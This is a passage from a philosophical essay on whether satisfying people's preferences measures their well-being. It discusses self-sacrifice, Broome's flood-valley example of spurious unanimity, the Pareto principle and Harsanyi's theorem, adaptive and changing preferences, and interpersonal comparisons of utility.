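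Sen's distinction helps separate two parts of the father's concern. His spells of guilt would have been bad for him, so he had some self-interested reason to avoid them. But they would have passed, and his main reason for dying was that his sons would do better. Parfit's wish for the stranger began with sympathy, but once they had parted, the stranger's health could no longer affect how Parfit felt.

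Sobel finds the distinction plausible but harder to draw than Sen suggests, because feeling pain at someone else's pain is often already a moral response. A woman who can't sleep for thinking about a famine seems to be both suffering and morally concerned. If she donates, we can't tell from her choice how much she gave for her own relief.

### Looking inside each life

Heathwood thinks his own theory can allow for self-sacrifice without leaving out any desires. On this theory, we compare a person's possible lives by adding up how far each would satisfy the desires she would have while living it, rather than by which life she prefers.

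Suppose that the father's desires have these strengths:

| What he wants | If he dies now | If he lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| His sons to go to college | +10 | −30 |
| Other things, now and later | −5 | +80 |
| Total | +5 | +50 |

The figure of −30 allows for years in which he still regrets that his sons missed college. Even so, the long life satisfies his desires far better, because in it he gets many more things that he wants. He can know this and still choose the short life, because when he chooses, he most wants his sons to go to college.

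Heathwood gives an example of how someone could vividly understand the totals and still prefer the lower one. An evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in luxury and loves it, while everyone else is miserable and she no longer minds. In the other, everyone else flourishes, but she toils, hates it and no longer cares how they are doing. The first life would satisfy her desires much better, but because she is benevolent, she can't bring herself to choose it.

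The father gives up future goods, so it matters that Heathwood's theory counts future desires. Heathwood also considers a sacrifice made within a single evening. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends, but she spends Friday night helping at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She stays there freely all evening, so she seems to want to be there more than she wants to be out dancing. Does Heathwood's theory then imply that the soup kitchen was better for her?

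It doesn't, because the theory compares the desires she has at the soup kitchen with those she would have had at the disco. There she might soon have wanted to dance to every song and hardly thought about the soup kitchen, in which case the disco would have been better for her. But if she would have spent the whole night there wishing she were helping, Heathwood thinks it is no longer clear that she loses anything by helping. This is plausible if she would have been too distracted to enjoy herself. If she would have enjoyed the dancing anyway, helping still looks to me like a sacrifice, though a much less obvious one than the father's.

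The theory handles the father's case well, but not the stranger's. It implies that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit if he still wants it when it happens.

Heathwood's answer about the father, like his answer about the man who won't go to the dentist, doesn't rescue the preference-satisfaction principle. To apply Heathwood's theory, an economist would need to know what people would have wanted if they had chosen differently. Alice's choice shows where she preferred to spend Friday, but nobody can observe the desires she would have had at the disco.

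### Counting only preferences about one's own life

Since the stranger's recovery isn't part of Parfit's life, perhaps the solution is to ignore preferences about anything outside one's own life. Parfit calls a theory of this kind the Success Theory. It doesn't require a person to notice when she gets what she wants. If you want other people not to deceive you, it is worse for you if they do, even if you never find out.

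Parfit uses two cases to show which preferences the theory counts. In both, he is in exile and can't hear from his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, the theory implies this isn't bad for him, because his wish that their lives go well is about their lives. But suppose he worked hard to bring them up well, and their lives go wrong partly because of his mistakes. He wanted to be a successful parent, and that wish is about his own life, so his failure makes his life worse even if he never learns of it.

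Someone could try to avoid the restriction by saying that he wants *to live the life of* a person whose children do well. Parfit answers that this isn't really a desire about one's own life. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true of Confucius that he lived on a planet where someone later cut his cheek, but nothing has happened to Confucius.

The Success Theory gives the right answer about the stranger. Its answer about Overvold's father depends on what he wants. If he simply wants his sons to be educated, his wish does not count under the theory, and the long life is better for him. But he may also want to be a father who provided for his sons. Parfit thinks that a wish of this kind counts even if its success or failure comes after death. If the father's wish is strong enough, the theory implies that dying was best for him.

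Overvold instead counts only rational desires for outcomes that, as a matter of logic, can occur at a given time only if the person exists at that time. The stranger can recover whether or not Parfit exists, and the sons can go to college after their father's death, so neither desire counts. On this view, the best option for the father is the one he would most want if he knew all the facts and only his remaining desires moved him. Presumably he would want to stay alive, so his death is a sacrifice.

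This test is more precise than Parfit's, but it fails to exclude some desires that it should. You have to exist to do your duty, so the test counts a wish to do your duty as a wish for your own good, however much worse off that leaves you. If the father thinks of paying the college fees as his duty, the test may again count him as making no sacrifice. Sobel and Barrett both make this objection.

The test also leaves out too much. Heathwood uses sports fans to argue against both restrictions. A fan may care about her team as much as she cares about most things in her own life, and its victory seems to be something good in her life, even though it isn't about her and could have happened without her.

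An economist who adopted either restriction would have to know what people want from the things they choose. Suppose a man buys life insurance. He may want his children to be secure, or he may want to be someone who provides for them. Parfit's theory treats these wishes differently, but either could lead him to buy the insurance.

### Leaving out moral preferences

Sobel argues that preferences formed from moral concern shouldn't count as measures of a person's well-being. One of his arguments uses a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Iago wants a whole cake to himself. Desdemona would happily eat all of it if her leftovers would go to waste, but she thinks an equal split would be fair, so she prefers that.

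Now suppose we treat their preferences as measures of their good and split the difference. Iago wants all of the cake and Desdemona wants half, so he gets three-quarters and she gets a quarter. If she accepts this as fair and changes her preference to match, the next compromise gives her an eighth, and the one after that a sixteenth. If this continues, Iago ends up with nearly the whole cake because he is greedy and she is fair.

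Something has clearly gone wrong, because Desdemona's preference for half the cake shows what she thinks is fair. Her readiness to eat all of it if the rest would go to waste is better evidence of how much she likes cake. Kenneth Arrow admitted in reply to Gibbard that the problem had always bothered him. He wrote that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable", but said he found it hard to state a coherent position.

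The city choosing between a concert hall and a swimming pool could make the same mistake. Suppose a woman who never swims prefers the pool because her neighbours' children would use it. If the city counts the children's benefit and then counts her preference as a benefit to her, it counts their benefit twice.

Sobel thinks it is not enough to remove only moral preferences, because people also make sacrifices for a family, a team or a country without being moved by morality in general. He imagines wanting to maximise the well-being of people named David, a preference that would be neither moral nor closely connected with his own good.

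The father is probably moved by love for his sons rather than by any moral principle. If we remove only moral preferences, his preference for the short life still counts, and the theory implies that he lost nothing. Parfit's wish about the stranger is a borderline case, since it might come from moral concern for a fellow human being or just from liking the person.

Sobel concludes that a plausible theory has to exclude more than moral preferences, but he doubts that anyone has worked out which other preferences to exclude. He adds that economists who combine people's preferences into a social decision have to find out whether the preferences people state already reflect concern for others before they can compare one person's well-being with another's.

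### For whose sake?

Barrett offers a simple answer to the question Sobel leaves open. The "scope problem", as he and other philosophers call it, is that people have many sensible desires for things that don't seem to affect their own welfare. He proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that she desires it *for her own sake*. He says the idea isn't very original, since Stephen Darwall proposed something similar for a different theory in 2002, but he thinks philosophers have dismissed it too quickly.

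Philosophers usually describe a desire by saying who has it, what it is for and how strong it is. Barrett adds a fourth element, which he calls the target:

> D(A, x, s, t): person A desires, with strength s, that x happen, for the sake of t.

He needs the target to explain differences that the other three elements can't explain. Suppose a woman might win a prestigious award, and she accuses her father of wanting her to win for his own sake rather than hers. Whether or not she is right, he wants her to win, and his desire may be equally strong. The only difference is for whose sake he wants it. A desire can also have more than one target, as when you want a joint project to succeed partly for your own sake and partly for your partner's.

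Barrett argues that we can't do without targets by saying that the selfish father wants his daughter to win only as a means to a warm glow. He points out that targets can differ even when a person wants something as an end in itself. If a friend's child is in danger, you may want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's sake or for nobody's in particular, and in each case you need not want it as a means to anything else. Barrett therefore takes the target to be a basic psychological fact about a desire, though he says his solution would also work if someone found a satisfactory way to define targets.

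On this theory, Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit. The theory also explains why a child's success can be good for a parent. People in close relationships want things to go well for each other partly for their own sakes. In Barrett's example, a parent asks a child to wear a helmet "for me" and means it selfishly.

We can apply the theory to Overvold's father with invented numbers. Suppose his desire for his sons to go to college has a strength of 10, with 8 for their sake and 2 for his own. His desire for a long life has a strength of 6, all for his own sake. He chooses college for his sons because 10 is more than 6, but the long life is better for him because 6 is more than 2. So he can prefer what is worse for him without making a mistake.

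Parfit might instead have wanted the stranger to recover for Parfit's own sake. Barrett thinks that whether the recovery would then be good for Parfit depends on why he wanted it. If he felt that he had met a kindred spirit, it might well be good for him, as a friend's recovery would be. Without some such reason, the desire would be as strange as wanting exactly 92 friends. Barrett says that this is the separate problem of worthless desires, of which Rawls's grass-counter is another example, and he doesn't try to solve it.

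The most serious objection to Barrett's theory is that it may be circular. If wanting something for your own sake just means wanting it because it is good for you, the theory explains what is good for you in terms of what is good for you. Barrett answers that wanting something for someone's sake is a fact about your mind, and you can be wrong about whether it will benefit them. He also argues that you can want something for a person's sake without thinking it will make them better off. A parent might say to an adult child who is happily living an immoral life, "I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off."

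That example answers the charge of circularity but raises a difficulty. If the parent can want this for the child's sake, the child could presumably come to want to be good for her own sake, while believing that it would make her worse off. Barrett accepts that being morally upright benefits someone who wants it for her own sake, and his theory implies that becoming good would benefit the child in at least one respect, whatever she believes. But if the parent can want something for the child's sake without wanting it for her welfare, it is less obvious why what the child wants for her own sake should determine her welfare.

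Even so, Barrett's proposal handles the cases of the father and the stranger better than the other proposals do. It counts the fan's joy in her team's victory if she wants the team to win partly for her own sake, but not a duty that someone performs purely for others.

It is also the hardest of these theories to apply to choices. The father's choice shows only that his desire for his sons' education was stronger than his desire for a long life. He would have made the same choice if he had wanted their education entirely for his own sake, in which case he would have chosen what was best for him.

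An economist can sometimes learn more by observing what people do when nobody else is affected, as when Desdemona eats the whole cake because the rest would go to waste. This is harder with the man who buys life insurance. If he cancelled the policy once his children were rich, we could conclude he had bought it to make them secure. But we still wouldn't know how much he wanted that for their sake and how much for his own. We could ask him, but he might not know, and he might prefer to think he did it for them.

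## What if people disagree about probabilities, and should their preferences decide anyway?

The father in Overvold's example put his sons first, and Broome had a false belief about his teeth. Broome also describes a valley where every farmer is rational, well informed and thinking of her own prospects, yet they all prefer an option that can't be better for all of them.

A river runs between dikes through the valley, with equal numbers of farmers living on each side. Everyone knows that within a few years a great flood will breach the dikes on one side and ruin the farmers there. The farmers on the other side will then have less competition and grow rich. The government could prevent the flood with expensive engineering works, but it would tax all the farmers to pay for them, leaving everyone modestly prosperous.

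Suppose a ruined farmer has a well-being of 0, a modestly prosperous one 60 and a rich one 100.

| | If the river would go left | If the river would go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build the works | Everyone has 60 | Everyone has 60 |
| Don't build them | Left side 0, right side 100 | Left side 100, right side 0 |

Broome asks readers to adjust the details until they are sure building is better. With these numbers, one farmer from each side would have 120 between them if the works were built and 100 if they were not, whichever way the river would go.

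But the farmers are optimists, and each thinks the river will probably hit the other side. A farmer who thinks her own side has a 0.8 probability of escaping expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 without the works. That is more than 60, so she would rather not have them. If the others are equally optimistic, they all agree with her.

Now let p be the probability that the left side escapes. Without the works, the expected well-being of each farmer is:

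- 100p on the left side;
- 100(1 − p) on the right side.

These always add up to 100, so they can't both be more than 60. Forgoing the works therefore can't be better for everyone, although everyone prefers it. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, forgoing them is worse for everyone.

This is also a counterexample to the idealised version of the preference-satisfaction principle, unless being well informed includes knowing which way the river will go. Broome calls the objection "arcane and rather uninteresting", and he uses the valley mainly to explain why people find the principle attractive.

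The calculation assumes that one prospect (an option with an uncertain outcome) is better for a person than another if it gives her more expected well-being. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, calls this kind of assumption Bernoulli's hypothesis. The hypothesis might be false, since a guaranteed hour of philosophy may be better than a gamble that averages an hour. But if risk makes a prospect worse, forgoing the works is even less attractive. The argument would fail only if risk could make a prospect better, as it would if we squared each amount of well-being before averaging. An even chance of ruin or wealth would then score 5,000 and modest prosperity only 3,600. It is hard to believe that an even chance of ruin is good for anyone in that way.

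### Whose probabilities count?

Broome's argument also needs the premise that anyone judging what is good for the farmers must use the same probabilities for all of them. Someone who thinks the river will probably go right can say that forgoing the works is better for the left-side farmers, but she must then say it is worse for the right-side farmers, whatever they believe. Broome thinks a one-off event like this flood has no objectively correct probability, so he doesn't assume that hers is correct.

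The alternative is to judge each person's good by her own beliefs. In *Probability in Ethics*, McCarthy describes a principle on which a prospect is better overall if it is better for each person relative to her own probabilities. He says it may appeal to someone who thinks ethics should find a fair compromise between people with different beliefs and goals. But it has what he calls an "apparent pathology", because it can rank one prospect above another that is certain to turn out better. This happens in the valley if the works are better whichever way the river would go.

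None of the farmers believes that forgoing the works is better for everyone. A left-side farmer who expects 80 for herself without the works expects only 20 for a farmer across the river, so she thinks the works would be better for him. To conclude that forgoing them is better for everyone, we have to accept each farmer's opinion about her own side and ignore her opinion about the other side.

Judging people's good by their own beliefs also makes it too hard for them to be wrong about what is better for them. The thirsty man thought the polluted river was clean, so relative to his beliefs it was better for him to drink. We can agree that he chose sensibly, but a friend who knew about the pollution would want to tell him that drinking was worse for him, and Broome's premise lets her say so.

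Another approach leaves probabilities out and considers only what would actually happen. McCarthy discusses it using an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can give a patient drug A, which would partly cure a minor complaint. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor doesn't know which. On this view, the best choice is whichever of B and C would cure the patient, though it would be reckless to guess. In the valley, this view implies that forgoing the works is better for the side the river would spare and worse for the other side, so it doesn't make forgoing them better for everyone either.

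A defender of the idealised version might instead doubt that the farmers are rational. Each would presumably have believed the opposite if she had lived on the other bank, which looks like wishful thinking. Broome stipulates that each farmer merely started out optimistic, then updated her probabilities correctly on all the available information. This is enough for rationality on the standard theory of subjective probability, but that theory is very permissive. As McCarthy points out, it allows someone to think it highly likely that the world will end before teatime.

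However, the example doesn't depend on wishful thinking. Perhaps the left-side farmers think that heavy building in the town has weakened the right-hand dike, while the right-side farmers worry more about a tight bend where the river presses on the left one. Reasonable people can disagree about this, and the arithmetic is the same.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this sort of agreement "spurious unanimity". In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) imagines a poor country with old traditions. A bridge over the river on its border would connect it to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect an influx of goods and techniques to sweep away their backward way of life. The rest treasure that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring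 only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but whichever group is right about its effects, the other would be disappointed.

Mongin argues that someone who judges on behalf of a whole society needs reasons, and that people's preferring something isn't in itself a reason. If she may draw only on people's own reasons, and these conflict, she has no basis for a verdict, but that doesn't commit her to opposing the bridge.

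*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, although either could back out. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If q is a man's probability of winning, he prefers to fight only if q − 5(1 − q) is more than 0, so q must be more than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. Both men can be that confident, but they can't both be right, because their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

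Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody is uncertain. In another version of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The cynics welcome the first effect and regret the second, while the sentimentalists feel the opposite. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge, and Mongin again denies that their agreement settles anything.

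This version is less convincing as a general objection to relying on agreement, because people often agree to trade for opposite reasons. A baker sells a loaf because she would rather have the money, and her customer buys it because he would rather have the loaf. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, defend the usual view that trade based on different tastes is desirable, since tastes can't be wrong. But when people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. So Gilboa and colleagues count unanimous preferences only if some shared set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. The sale of the loaf passes this test, but the duel and the valley fail it, because no single probability would make both gentlemen want to fight or both sides of the valley want to forgo the works.

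### Linking people's good to what is good overall

Economists usually move from individual preferences to a judgement about society by means of the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

> **Pareto principle.** If someone prefers A to B and no one prefers B to A, then A is better than B.

In the valley, this implies that forgoing the works is better. If building them is in fact better, as Broome asked his readers to assume, the Pareto principle is false. Broome (1991), in *Weighing Goods*, calls it "an ill-begotten hybrid", because it tries to link people's preferences with what is good overall. He thinks we should link their preferences with what should come about, as democrats do, or else link what is good for each of them with what is good overall. The principle of personal good makes the second of these links:

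> **Principle of personal good.** If A is at least as good as B for everyone, and better for someone, then A is better than B. If A and B are equally good for everyone, they are equally good.

Anyone who accepts the preference-satisfaction principle will find it hard to tell these two principles apart, because she thinks people prefer exactly what is better for them. Mongin quotes the welfare economist J. de V. Graaff, who in 1957 defined a person's welfare in terms of her preferences. Confusion between the two principles probably explains much of the Pareto principle's appeal. It is hard to deny that something is better if it is better for everyone, and people who equate good with preference think they are saying the same thing when they state the Pareto principle.

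The principle of personal good supports a more cautious conclusion about the valley. It implies that building is better if p is between 0.4 and 0.6, since the works are then better for everyone. If p is 0.8, forgoing the works is better for each left-side farmer by 20 and worse for each right-side farmer by 40, and the principle doesn't determine how to weigh the gains against the losses.

### What changes in Harsanyi's theorem?

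In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about this kind of weighing. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society's preferences respect the Pareto principle. He showed that society must then rank prospects by a sum of utilities, each representing one person's preferences.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where the sum comes from. They follow Broome in stating the theorem in terms of what is good for people rather than what they prefer. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both dislike coconuts. Compare two ways of using a fair coin:

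| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Separately | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. So the two arrangements are equally good for each of them, and by the principle of personal good they are equally good overall. If V is the overall value of an outcome, then:

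½V(both get their fruit) + ½V(neither does) = ½V(only Ann does) + ½V(only Bob does)

Let the value of two coconuts be 0. Then the value of both getting their fruit equals the value of only Ann getting hers plus the value of only Bob getting his. The full theorem extends this reasoning to any number of people and outcomes.

Someone who cares about equality might object that the first arrangement is better, because it never gives one of them a treat and the other a coconut. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention several philosophers, including Rabinowicz, who accept the principle when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are uncertain.

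Harsanyi assumed that everyone knows the objective probabilities. The version about preferences runs into trouble if people have their own probabilities instead. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) describes what he calls the Probability Agreement Theorem. If the theorem's three assumptions hold, everyone must agree with everyone else, and with society, about the probability of every event. People rarely agree that much, so the assumptions usually can't all be true.

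We can see the conflict in the valley. Suppose the government thinks it would be equally bad for the flood to ruin either side.

1. If a fair coin decided which side to ruin, every farmer would expect 50, so they would all prefer the works. By the Pareto principle, the works are better than the coin toss.
2. The government thinks the two possible results of the toss are equally bad, so it must think the works are better than either of them.
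3. Forgoing the works is certain to lead to one of those results, so the works are better than forgoing them.
4. But every farmer prefers to forgo the works, so by the Pareto principle forgoing them is better.

The government can't accept both of the last two steps. It could avoid the conflict by favouring one side of the valley, but that would be an unattractive solution.

Broome solves this by interpreting the theorem as being about good. People's actual beliefs then don't have to agree, because whoever judges what is good for the farmers uses one set of probabilities for all of them. The theorem then implies that one prospect is better than another if it has a greater sum of utilities representing what is good for each person, whatever they prefer. If Bernoulli's hypothesis is true and we can compare the farmers' well-being, we can add up the amounts in the table. The works are then better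 for any value of p, because two farmers from opposite sides together have 120 with the works and an expected 100 without them.

Some economists keep the Pareto principle but apply it only to final outcomes, where no uncertainty remains. Broome once argued for this himself. His 1990 paper explains why it is hard to do, using the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends as an outcome. A swimmer might get cramp and drown, so how much she wants to swim depends on how likely she thinks these things are. Broome considers this objection strong but not conclusive, since a complete history of the world might count as a final outcome.

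Gilboa and colleagues restrict the principle in a different way, applying it only to choices where everyone agrees on all the relevant probabilities. They prove that society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of people's probabilities. If half the farmers give the left side a 0.8 chance of escaping and half give it 0.2, and we weight them equally, society's probability is 0.5, and at that probability the works are better for everyone.

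But even people who agree on a probability can all be wrong, as Mongin shows with an example about an urn. Suppose one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball in private, put it back, and say whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other person drew a black one, so she says odd. If both say odd, an observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. Averaging their opinions would still give odd a probability of 90 per cent.

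*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out a related problem with the restricted principle, which can require society to adopt a preference that everyone would give up if they pooled their private information.

### Should the farmers get what they prefer?

Although Broome thinks building the works is better, he is inclined to say that the government shouldn't build them, because everyone is against them. People who believe in democracy are often in this position. Someone who votes for a new library and loses may still think the library was the best option, but that the council shouldn't build it.

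Broome traces the appeal of the preference-satisfaction principle to economists' political views. Economists tend to be liberals who want people to manage their own private lives, and democrats who want public decisions to follow the people's choices. These are views about what should happen, and they don't imply any theory about what is good for people. So an economist who favours a policy has to decide whether she favours it because it is best or because people want it.

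In a 1994 paper, *Structured and unstructured valuation*, Broome argues that cost-benefit analysis should look for the best option rather than the one that ought to come about. It should therefore use people's preferences about the parts or aspects of each option, and combine them with a theory of how those parts or aspects contribute to the option's value. In the valley, an economist might ask the farmers how they compare ruin, modest prosperity and wealth, then get the probabilities from an engineer. If she asked the farmers whether they wanted the works, their answers would also reflect their conflicting beliefs about the river.

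Should unanimous preferences always decide what is done? Mongin warns against confusing preferences with votes, since people sometimes vote strategically for something they don't prefer. The farmers may also have children who would share their ruin without having had a say. And many people who would let the farmers take their chances would still want the law to forbid duels. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men prefer it. They don't take a position on whether it should go ahead. Broome's distinction is compatible with all these views, but we can't use it to decide which is right.

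### Is it paternalistic to separate good from preference?

Broome expected economists to find his approach paternalistic. In the preface to *Weighing Goods*, he answers that merely speaking of a person's good, which may or may not depend on her preferences, isn't paternalistic. Paternalism usually means interfering with someone for her own benefit. An official who thinks the farmers are making a mistake can publish the engineers' report, argue for the works at a public meeting and then accept the farmers' decision.

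We need the distinction between what a person prefers and what is better for her to say what is wrong with paternalism. If whatever she preferred were better for her, nobody could benefit her by overriding her preferences, and every paternalist would be wrong about the facts. But liberals object to some interference even when it would make the person better off.

The worry partly remains, because officials who think they know what is better for people may be more tempted to impose it. How serious this is depends partly on how they know. In the valley, the official doesn't need to trust her own view of the river over the farmers', since no probability would make forgoing the works better for everyone. But suppose only one farm is at risk, and the farmer thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of escaping and growing rich, while the official thinks her chance is 50 per cent. The works are better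 for the farmer on the official's probabilities but worse on the farmer's. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, so the official's case depends entirely on whether she knows more about rivers than the farmer does.

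## What if preferences change, or different people must be compared?

The argument about the valley assumed that each farmer's tastes stayed the same whatever happened to her, and that a well-being of 60 was as good for a farmer on one bank as for a farmer on the other. But people's tastes often depend on how they live, and we may not be able to tell from their preferences how one person's well-being compares with another's.

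Broome approaches the first problem with an example about comfort and excitement. To adapt it slightly, suppose a woman grows more attached to comfort the more of it she has. Let h be the comfort she has now, and let c and e be the comfort and excitement in a life she is considering. This formula represents her preferences:

> U = (h/100) log c + (1 − h/100) log e

So does this one:

> V = log c + (100/h − 1) log e

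V is just U multiplied by 100/h. While h stays the same, that can't change the order of her options.

Now let her compare a comfortable life, with 60 units of comfort and 41 of excitement, and an exciting life, with 40 units of comfort and 60 of excitement. With natural logarithms, the formulas give these figures:

| Comfort she has now | U of comfortable life | U of exciting life | V of comfortable life | V of exciting life |
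| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 3.942 | 3.851 | 6.57 | 6.42 |
| 40 | 3.866 | 3.932 | 9.66 | 9.83 |

U and V agree in each row. She prefers whichever life she is living, comfortable or exciting.

So which is better for her? It is tempting to give each life the score she would give it while living it. To do this, we put c in place of h:

> W = (c/100) log c + (1 − c/100) log e
>
> W′ = log c + (100/c − 1) log e

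The comfortable life scores higher on W, by 3.942 to 3.932, but the exciting life scores higher on W′, by 9.83 to 6.57. Since W and W′ come from formulas that represent the same preferences, we have no reason to trust one more than the other, and Broome concludes that neither measures how well off she is. Each compares a figure from the top row with a figure from the bottom row, but her preferences don't put the two rows on a common scale.

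Broome argues that a cause of preference is not an object of preference. Her present comfort causes her preferences, while the comfort in the lives she considers is one of the things her preferences are about. The mistake is easier to see if we suppose that her age, rather than her present comfort, determines how much weight she gives to comfort. Between the ages of 40 and 60, the U of the comfortable life would rise from 3.866 to 3.942 and its V would fall, but the rise in U wouldn't mean that she likes getting older.

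### Whisky and bread

The economist Menahem Yaari made this mistake in a 1978 model of addiction, although Broome notes that he avoided it in a later paper. In Broome's simplified version, a woman consumes whisky and bread on two occasions. The more whisky she drinks the first time (w₁), the more bread she will give up for whisky the second time. Either of these formulas represents her later preferences between whisky (w₂) and bread (b₂):

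> U₂ = w₁w₂ + b₂
>
> U₂′ = w₂ + b₂/w₁

Suppose she will have two whiskies and three slices of bread on the second occasion. If she had one whisky the first time, both formulas give 5. If she had three whiskies, the first formula gives 9 and the second gives 3.

Yaari assumed that one pattern of consumption is better for a person than another if it raises her utility at some time and never lowers it. An extra whisky now therefore seems to do her good later if we use the first formula, and harm if we use the second. Neither conclusion follows, because by then she may not care how much she drank earlier.

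The earlier whisky may still harm her, for example by damaging her liver or leaving her with a craving she can't afford to satisfy. But we don't learn this from the change in her utility. Likewise, the habit that Allcott and colleagues found among users doesn't show whether using social media today makes tomorrow better or worse for them.

### Wanting less because there is less to have

Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to what she can get. Imagine a girl who grows up where girls don't go to school. At first she longs to go, but eventually she comes to prefer staying at home. The preference-satisfaction principle then implies that staying at home is better for her. She used to be frustrated and now has what she wants, but that is no evidence that she is better off, because the comparison is between her satisfaction under two different sets of preferences,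 as with W and W′.

We can't dismiss a preference just because someone formed it by adjusting to her circumstances. A violinist who loses a finger might adjust by taking up singing, and singing may be very good for her. Voorhoeve says that coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment might discredit a person's new view of her welfare. This seems right, but to decide which limits are undue, we need some idea of what people ought to be able to have, and that idea can't come from the preferences we are assessing.

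The girl's preference might change if she knew more. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, says that a well-informed person should know whether her preferences came from indoctrination or from adapting to adversity. Some people would drop a preference once they learnt that it arose in one of these ways. But the girl might learn why she lost interest in school and still prefer to stay at home. The idealised version of the principle would then imply that staying at home is better for her, which is hard to accept.

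### Should old or new preferences count?

Voorhoeve leaves oppression aside and argues that even an innocent change of preferences causes problems. Paul is a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker. But he would then acquire a banker's tastes and lose interest in art, and he doesn't want that to happen. Voorhoeve thinks such preferences about our own preferences are important, because part of being devoted to art, a cause or a friend is wanting to go on caring about them.

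He measures how far a life satisfies Paul's preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. The life Paul ranks highest, as a successful artist with an artist's tastes, scores 1, and the life he ranks lowest, as a struggling artist with a banker's tastes, scores 0. Paul's present life scores 0.8 if he is indifferent between keeping it and taking a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best life and a 0.2 chance of the worst. Life as a successful banker with a banker's tastes scores only 0.3 by his present preferences, but once he was living it he would consider it the best life possible and give it 1.

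Voorhoeve considers two ways to judge whether the change would make Paul better off:

- **By the preferences he has in each life.** Becoming a banker raises his score from 0.8 to 1. But this ignores his present wish to remain someone who cares about art.
- **By his present preferences throughout.** Becoming a banker lowers his score from 0.8 to 0.3. But suppose he becomes one anyway and is delighted, and somebody then offers to give him back his old life and tastes. We would have to say that this would benefit him, because of values he no longer holds.

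Averaging a person's preferences over time doesn't help much. Suppose Paul has an artist's preferences for 30 years and a banker's for 10, and we weight each set by how long he holds it. Evening classes in art appreciation might then count as good for him while he is a banker, even if he sees no point in them.

Not every change of taste raises this problem. Someone who cares only about how much she enjoys her dinner may come to prefer steak to fish. She ranks dinners by enjoyment both before and after the change, so we can use that ranking throughout.

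Broome's example suggests a further objection to judging each life by the preferences Paul has in it. The 0.8 comes from a scale that represents an artist's preferences, and the 1 from a scale that represents a banker's. We could halve all the banker's figures without changing the preferences they represent, and becoming a banker would then lower Paul's score from 0.8 to 0.5. To conclude that he would be better off as a banker, we need some other reason to think that the best life by a banker's standards is as good as the best life by an artist's.

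Voorhoeve suggests that a public standard of welfare should instead use a list of things that people with different values can recognise as important, such as health, leisure, family life and success in one's main endeavours. It would also include whatever helps people to keep or develop the tastes they want to have. You might object that a list doesn't fully respect each person's own view of her welfare. Voorhoeve answers that a measure based on preferences can't do this either if her view changes. A list may well be the best a government can do, but it probably won't settle whether Paul should go to business school. Perhaps neither life is better for him. Broome thinks this is true of many choices between careers.

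### Is it good to want what is easy to get?

Suppose a drug would make you want exactly what you already have. If a person's good consists in having their preferences satisfied, whatever those preferences are, taking the drug seems an excellent choice. It seems less attractive on Rabinowicz's view that value lies in the things we want, because the drug gives you nothing you now want, except perhaps contentment.

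Voorhoeve points out that someone who ranked possible tastes only by how easily she could satisfy them couldn't be devoted to anything. A father who wants his seriously ill daughter to recover, for example, would not take a pill that stopped him caring.

Still, it is often sensible to acquire a cheap taste. A student who learns to enjoy lentils eats well and has money left over. But she already wanted good meals and spare money, so her present preferences give her a reason to learn. The drug gives most people no reason of this kind. (Once they had taken it they might be glad they had, so the choice between old and new preferences arises here too.)

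### Two people at one game

Paul the artist and Paul the banker are a little like two different people, and it is just as hard to put the preferences of two actual people on a common scale. Hammond (2013), in *Extending the Original Position*, imagines a cricket enthusiast and a baseball fan who might go together to one game or the other. Suppose these utilities represent their preferences:

| | Cricket | Baseball |
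| --- | --- | --- |
| Cricket enthusiast | 3 | 1 |
| Baseball fan | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 3 |

Cricket has the higher total. But if we multiply both of the baseball fan's figures by 10, they represent his preferences just as well, and baseball has the higher total, 21 to 13. As Hammond notes, a suitable choice of multipliers can make any one person a dictator.

Some comparisons of well-being between people are obvious, though most ordinalists rejected them all. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that they are both better off than the average slave in ancient Rome. We can also compare gains and losses. In one of their examples, Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child because he loses much less than the child can expect to gain. Greaves and Lederman think we should abandon any theory of well-being that can't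 account for such facts.

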